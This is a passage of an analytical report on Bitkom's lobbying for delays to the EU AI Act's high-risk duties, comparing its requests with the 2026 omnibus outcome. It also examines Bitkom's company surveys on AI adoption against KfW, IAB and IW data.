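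The German government was leaning towards a delay before either of Bitkom's mailings. Table.Media (2025) reported that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for more time for companies in May 2025 and told a meeting of EU ministers in early June that Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines", giving the missing standards as the reason. MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* describes a push for a one-year delay, lighter duties for small companies and removal of the fundamental rights assessment. Bitkom wanted a delay twice as long. Germany submitted a position paper on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU (2026), eight days after Bitkom's second mailing, which left little time for that mailing to change the government's position.

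On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop", as reported in Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They wanted the same length of delay as Bitkom, but also wanted it to cover the rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI), which were due to apply a month later. For those rules, Bitkom had asked only for extra time for companies that signed the Code of Practice. The Commission was not prepared to offer a general grace period at that stage. In November it proposed a postponement that left the GPAI duties in place.

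Other German industry associations had similar demands. ZVEI (2025), which represents the electrical and digital industry, wanted to tie the deadlines to the publication of the standards. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the BDI asked for at least 24 months, like Bitkom, and also wanted the deadlines tied to the standards.

### What the AI omnibus granted

The Commission originally proposed that the Annex III duties apply six months after the standards or other compliance tools were ready, and the Annex I duties 12 months after, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Bitkom objected that six months was too short and that companies could not plan around a date the Commission might trigger at any time. It wanted a fixed delay of 24 months.

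It also called for a separate law for the delay, since EU laws had taken an average of 20 months to negotiate in the previous parliamentary term and only about seven months remained. On 12 March 2026, Bitkom and more than 40 other associations repeated this request in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) and again asked to move all Section A products to Section B.

The EU institutions kept the delay and the other AI Act amendments in one law and still finished in about eight months. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have taken effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) sets out the final terms, which compare with Bitkom's requests as follows.

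| Subject | Original rule | Bitkom's request | Outcome | Delay asked / granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | At least 24 months more | 2 December 2027 | 24 / 16 months |
| Annex I systems | Duties from 2 August 2027 | At least 24 months more | 2 August 2028 | 24 / 12 months |
| Transparency duties | From 2 August 2026 | 12 months more for all of them (2026 paper) | 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by systems already on the market; no change for the rest | 12 / 4 months for marking, 12 / 0 for the rest |
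| Machinery | High-risk duties apply directly (Section A) | Move all Section A products to Section B | Only machinery moves | – |
| EU database | Registration even of Annex III systems judged not high-risk | Abolish the database (2025 paper) | Database stays, with simpler registration for those systems | – |

Bitkom did best on timing. It got two thirds of the delay it wanted for Annex III and half for Annex I, with fixed dates for both. On marking AI-generated content, it got less than the six months the Commission had first proposed.

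Bitkom achieved much less on the substance of the Act. The Parliament and the Council rejected even the Commission's modest proposal to end registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. They also kept the rule that providers may process sensitive personal data to correct bias only where "strictly necessary", a test that Bitkom wanted to relax. Neither Cooley nor White & Case lists the fundamental rights assessment, source code access or Article 82 among the provisions that the omnibus removed. The omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

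Even the machinery change mainly moves requirements from one law to another. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission may limit overlapping duties only if sector law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

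In a statement from Bitkom (2026) on 7 May 2026, the day of the political agreement, Susanne Dehmel called the agreement a good signal for industrial AI and said the urgently needed delay would create more legal certainty. But she thought the compromise fell short of what was possible and necessary. She wanted to extend the machinery solution to medical devices and radio equipment, and to postpone the transparency duties for operators of generative AI.

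The overlap between Bitkom's requests and the result does not prove that Bitkom influenced it. Several others have claimed some credit. In KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025), Kilian said that many of his association's proposals appeared in the Commission's draft. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) stated that it had been leading industry's calls for simplification since early 2025. Bavaria's digital minister claimed to have been the first in Germany to demand the delay publicly, according to the Bavarian government (2026). The Commission could also see without lobbying that the standards were late. Stronger evidence would be wording that appeared first in a Bitkom paper and then in the law, or an account from an official involved in the drafting.

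### Objections to the delay and to deregulation

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and other civil rights organisations published positions against the omnibus, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026). The news site CryptoPolitan reported that some members of the European Parliament warned that a delay would damage its credibility on digital rules and invite more lobbying. Others thought European companies needed some flexibility.

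The worry about credibility is reasonable, because a company that prepared for August 2026 spent money that its slower competitors could put off spending, and next time it may wait too. Industry groups reply that nobody can prepare properly for requirements that lack standards. In their joint statement, DIGITALEUROPE, Bitkom and the other signatories also pointed out that the EU had quickly postponed its sustainability reporting rules in 2025. That precedent shows that the EU can delay rules quickly, but it also supports the critics' fear that postponement is becoming a habit.

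A more serious objection is that the delay will have permanent effects, because the longer it lasts, the more products will be exempt from the high-risk duties. The duties don't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin, unless the design changes significantly. As Cooley explains, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in 2029 that has never had to meet the duties, if it was on sale by December 2027 and has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

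Bitkom defended this exemption and wanted a firmer legal basis for it, arguing that some products take years to develop and certify and that counting individual units makes little sense for software. The argument is convincing for a medical scanner, which has to pass a safety assessment under other laws anyway, but less so for recruitment software. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply to such software, but no product regulator has to approve it before it goes on sale. So the delay probably harms the public more in the Annex III fields, where it is also four months longer.

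The proposal to drop the fundamental rights assessment is open to a similar objection, because it would have removed requirements that don't duplicate the data protection assessment. Article 27 requires deployers to describe their arrangements for human oversight and complaints, which a data protection assessment need not cover. Bitkom was right that the two assessments overlap, since both consider people's rights and freedoms. The Act already lets deployers reuse work from one for the other, and Bitkom's 2025 idea of a single document was a sensible way to save effort.

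Industry's most general reply to its critics is that compliance is expensive. The joint statement cites a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000, and up to €150,000 a year after that. It also gives a higher initial figure of €600,000, based on the same study by Kilian that Bitkom used for its 12-month estimate. These costs are a good reason to simplify procedures and end duplicate tests, but a weaker reason to delay the Act, because, as White & Case point out, the later deadlines do not materially reduce the work companies have to do.

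## Company surveys and the argument about German competitiveness

Much of Bitkom's evidence on how the AI Act affects business comes from its own company surveys, which Wintergerst presents to the press. He uses them to argue that AI has become widespread in the German economy and that regulation is hindering it. The surveys support the first claim much better than the second.

### How Bitkom counts companies that use AI

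For each survey, Bitkom Research, the association's polling company, telephones about 600 companies with at least 20 employees. The interviewers speak to the person responsible for AI or digital technology, according to the methods section of Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). Bitkom then weights the answers with official turnover tax statistics to make them representative. It gives a margin of error of four percentage points for the whole sample, and the margin is wider for subgroups.

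Bitkom put the share of companies using AI at 20 percent in *Erstmals beschäftigt sich mehr als die Hälfte der Unternehmen mit KI* (2024), 36 percent in *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), 41 percent in *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026) and 57 percent in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026).

The 41 percent figure comes from a separate winter survey on digitalisation, while the other three come from Bitkom's summer survey on AI. The increase from 36 to 41 percent is small enough to be chance, but the increase from 20 to 57 percent over two years is too large for that.

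Some of Bitkom's other comparisons over time are less reliable. In 2025, Bitkom reported that 51 percent of companies saw no future for businesses that do not use AI, up from 48 percent in 2024. But the 2024 statement was about generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code), while the 2025 statement was about AI in general.

### Why KfW and IAB report lower figures

Two public institutions have published much lower figures. *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz vor allem in Unternehmen* (Zimmermann, 2026), from the state development bank KfW, reports that 20 percent of small and medium-sized companies used AI between 2022 and 2024. The labour research institute IAB (2026) found that the share of establishments using generative AI rose from 5 percent in 2023 to almost 25 percent in 2025.

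A third survey, from about the same time as Bitkom's, produced a higher figure. *KI in der Ausbildung bereits häufig im Einsatz* (Risius and Hornickel, 2026), written for the German Economic Institute (IW), reports that 49.6 percent of 866 companies were using AI in autumn 2025, according to their personnel managers.

| Survey | Respondents | Period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | 602 companies, 20 or more employees | June–July 2024 | Any AI | 20% |
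| Bitkom | 604 companies, 20 or more employees | July–August 2025 | Any AI | 36% |
| Bitkom | 604 companies, 20 or more employees | January–February 2026 | Any AI | 41% |
| Bitkom | 603 companies, 20 or more employees | July–August 2026 | Any AI | 57% |
| KfW (Zimmermann) | Small and medium-sized companies, including the smallest | Any time in 2022–2024 | Any AI, with a definition and examples | 20% |
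| IAB | Establishments of all sizes | 2025 | Generative AI only | Almost 25% |
| IW (Risius and Hornickel) | 866 companies | Autumn 2025 | Any AI | 49.6% |

Company size explains part of the gap between Bitkom's and KfW's figures. Zimmermann found that 19 percent of companies with fewer than five employees used AI, compared with 29 percent of those with 10 to 49 and 36 percent of those with 50 or more. Very small companies dominate KfW's average, but Bitkom does not survey them. However, size mattered little once Zimmermann controlled for research, digitalisation and the employment of graduates.

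KfW's figures suggest that around 30 percent of companies of the size Bitkom surveys had used AI, compared with the 20 percent Bitkom found in 2024. KfW counted any use over three years, while Bitkom asked about current use. KfW also began with a definition and examples such as text recognition and bots, which may have reminded people of software they would not otherwise have called AI. Bitkom's published question does not define AI, and Zimmermann (2026) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* that company surveys have no generally accepted definition.

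The IAB counts establishments, so a company with several sites can appear more than once. It covers only generative AI, but this probably makes little difference. In Baden-Württemberg, IAW's *AI has made its way into businesses in Baden-Württemberg* (2026) used the same IAB panel and found that 28 percent of businesses used generative AI and 31 percent used AI of any kind. Bitkom's own 2025 figure for generative AI is also close to the IAB's, with 26 percent of companies giving their staff access to it.

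The differences therefore do not suggest that Bitkom exaggerates. Its figure of 57 percent is plausible for companies with at least 20 employees in summer 2026, but it does not apply to German companies as a whole. Neither KfW nor the IAB has data recent enough to check the latest jump.

"Use" of AI can also be minimal. IAB's *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026) shows that staff used publicly available models in 90 percent of establishments with generative AI, and only 45 percent had spent any money on it in the previous financial year.

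### What companies said about the AI Act

In summer 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force, Bitkom asked companies how far several statements applied to them or matched their opinion. Bitkom's *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act* (2024) reported that 69 percent needed help dealing with the Act.

The base was all 602 companies, although 24 percent had never heard of the Act and only another 24 percent had begun to look into it. At least 45 percent of all companies were therefore asking for help with a law they had not yet examined. This shows demand for guidance, not a judgement on the Act. Views of the Act itself were mixed, with 62 percent expecting it to bring legal certainty and 45 percent fearing it would hinder AI development in Europe.

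A year later, 56 percent agreed that the Act created more disadvantages than advantages for German companies. Bitkom also reported that 93 percent of affected companies expected the Act to take a lot of effort, based on the 138 companies that considered themselves affected. When asked "Wie hoch schätzen Sie den Aufwand für die Umsetzung des AI-Acts?" (How high do you estimate the effort of implementing the AI Act to be?), 49 percent of them answered "very high" and 44 percent "rather high". These two groups together made up about one in five of all the companies surveyed. Another 41 percent of the full sample were still checking whether the Act affected them or had not looked at it.

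Some companies probably did not realize that the Act applied to them as users of AI. Wintergerst pointed out that it required every company using AI to train its staff. Yet only 23 percent of companies thought that the Act affected them as users, although 36 percent used AI.

Others may have overestimated their duties. In the affected group, 70 percent expected to have at least one high-risk system, and the average was 1.5. Yet companies using AI had only about two applications each, mostly in customer contact and marketing, where high-risk uses are rare. Only 14 percent of them used AI in personnel departments. Companies that wrongly believe their chatbot is high-risk will also expect too much work. Such mistakes would support Wintergerst's request for quick clarity and a federal contact point, but they would also make the 93 percent figure a poor measure of what the Act requires.

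Wintergerst used these results to call personally for the delay that Bitkom's position papers demanded. In Bitkom's press release of 15 September 2025, he said that the high-risk deadlines had to be postponed by at least two years. He warned that missing standards could otherwise cause "eine Innovationsvollbremsung im Hochrisiko-KI-Bereich" (an emergency stop for innovation in high-risk AI). But the survey could not support his warning, because the published questions did not cover whether the Act had led companies to stop or postpone projects.

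By summer 2026, two thirds of companies saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Act, according to dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026). More than a third considered themselves affected as users, and another third were still checking whether they were. dpa-AFX reports that 89 percent expected high or very high effort, but it is unclear whether this includes companies that were still checking. Opinion had worsened even though the EU had agreed in May to postpone the high-risk duties.

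### Why reported effort does not measure cost or lost innovation

An answer such as "very high" might mean two weeks of a manager's time at a company with 20 employees, or a new department at a bank. The companies were also making a forecast, since the high-risk duties did not yet apply when any of the surveys were conducted. Even an accurate cost figure would not show how much innovation the Act prevents, because a company may pay the cost and launch its product anyway. Stronger evidence would be records of hours and money spent once the duties apply, or a list of projects that companies dropped because of the Act.

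Agreement with a ready-made statement is also weak evidence of what people want from the law. In a 2025 Bitkom survey of 1,005 members of the public, the most common worry about AI, named by 52 percent, was that there were too few rules and controls. More than half of respondents also agreed that Germany should loosen AI regulation to become competitive.

The best evidence for Bitkom's case comes from its survey question about the biggest obstacles to using AI. In 2025, 53 percent of all companies named uncertainty about legal hurdles, and the same share named a lack of technical know-how. Among companies already using AI, only 34 percent named a lack of know-how, but 53 percent still named legal uncertainty, and 54 percent named data protection, compared with 48 percent of all companies. Experience seems to solve many internal problems, but not the legal ones. But these answers cover all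 law, including the GDPR, and do not show how much of the uncertainty comes from the AI Act.

Practical problems are more prominent in other surveys. Among the main obstacles, Zimmermann lists a lack of skilled staff, time and suitable data, and doubts about the security and reliability of AI, but not regulation. In a survey by the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), a third of companies saw no way to use AI.

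The number of companies using AI nearly tripled in the two years after the Act entered into force. In October 2024 Wintergerst warned against tying a regulatory "Klotz ans Bein" (a ball and chain) to AI. If he meant that the Act would keep ordinary companies from adopting AI, the figures are strong evidence that he was wrong. Bitkom's *28,7 Milliarden Euro für KI* (2026) also put growth in the German AI market at 48 percent for 2026.

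But use might have grown even faster without the Act, and the surveys include no comparable companies outside the EU. Most of the growth also came before the strictest duties applied, and much of it was in uses that the Act barely regulates. Marketing staff using ChatGPT at one company is not evidence of whether a manufacturer has given up on an AI-based diagnostic device. Wintergerst's warning about high-risk AI could still prove right. Testing it would require a survey of the companies that develop such systems, and only 1 percent of Bitkom's 2025 sample saw themselves as providers under the Act.

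### Competitiveness and the case for applying AI

Wintergerst argues that Germany can succeed in AI without building the best language model. In March 2026, he said that using AI where the German economy is strong also mattered, and named industry, pharmaceuticals and medical technology. In September 2025, however, he had said that Germany must not accept being merely an "Anwenderland" (a country that uses AI) and must become an "Anbieterland" (one that supplies it).

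The emphasis on application makes economic sense because German manufacturers have machines, customers and specialised data that a model developer lacks. Zimmermann considers AI's contribution to growth small so far, but reports that AI could make German output about 12.8 percent higher by 2037 if companies build it deeply into their processes and products. Most are far from doing so. Zimmermann found in KfW's data that 14 percent of small and medium-sized companies used AI to generate language, but only 3 percent used it for data analysis and 1 percent to move machines.

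In early 2026, 77 percent of companies using AI told Bitkom that it had improved their competitive position, and dpa-AFX reports a share of two thirds for the summer. These are the companies' own assessments. A competitive position is also relative, so any advantage early users gain shrinks as their competitors catch up. The lower summer figure would fit this explanation, though the two surveys may not be fully comparable.

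One company in three now believes that AI threatens its existence, up from 23 percent in 2025, and a third of users told Bitkom that they had started using AI mainly out of fear of being left behind. Wintergerst remarked that the same companies see AI as the decisive technology and fear that it will destroy them. Their worry is about competition, so lighter regulation would not necessarily ease it and could even help their competitors move faster.

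Wintergerst's case against overlapping rules is more relevant to a maker of medical devices than to an office that uses a chatbot. But Bitkom's published survey results do not show what medical technology companies think of the Act.

### Digital sovereignty and who would benefit

In 2025, 93 percent of companies told Bitkom that they would prefer AI from Germany, but they mostly use American products. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) shows that 76 percent of companies with AI used ChatGPT, up from 70 percent a year earlier, followed by Microsoft Copilot with 35 percent and Google's Gemini with 28 percent. Six percent used SAP's AI functions. No company reported using models from Mistral, the leading European developer.

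The two findings can be reconciled. Companies could name several preferred countries, and 51 percent also named the United States. A company can also state a preference in a survey without being willing to switch to a weaker or more expensive product. Wintergerst acknowledged this in 2025, when he said that German suppliers would succeed only if they matched foreign ones on performance and price.

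In September 2026 he put more responsibility on buyers, saying that anyone who wants digital sovereignty must give European suppliers a chance. He saw an opening for these suppliers in smaller, specialised systems that cost less to run, which is a more realistic goal than catching up with the largest American models. His position conflicts only mildly with the interests of some of Bitkom's American members, because he did not ask for a legal preference for European products.

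The AI Act does not by itself explain the American lead, because American providers must follow the same rules when they sell in the EU. Fixed compliance costs are harder on small European developers, but those developers also need customers and capital, and companies seem to recognise this. When Bitkom asked what the federal government should do for AI, 51 percent wanted support for German suppliers and 46 percent wanted a reform of the Act.

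Bitkom recommends making public institutions a driver of AI solutions, which in practice means that they would buy and use more of them. A public contract gives a young supplier income and a reference to show other buyers. The risk is that authorities pay more for a worse product because of where it comes from. Wintergerst did not make this recommendation in his comments on the surveys.

Wintergerst's company, Giesecke+Devrient, sells identity documents and security technology, so it could benefit from parts of this agenda, including public spending on digital identities and buyers' preference for European suppliers. In March 2026, he welcomed the planned introduction of the EU's digital identity wallet in Germany in 2027 and called for quick results. Bitkom's press release identified him only as the association's president, so readers could not learn from it about his company's interest.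 Many other Bitkom members share that interest, and it does not make his argument wrong.
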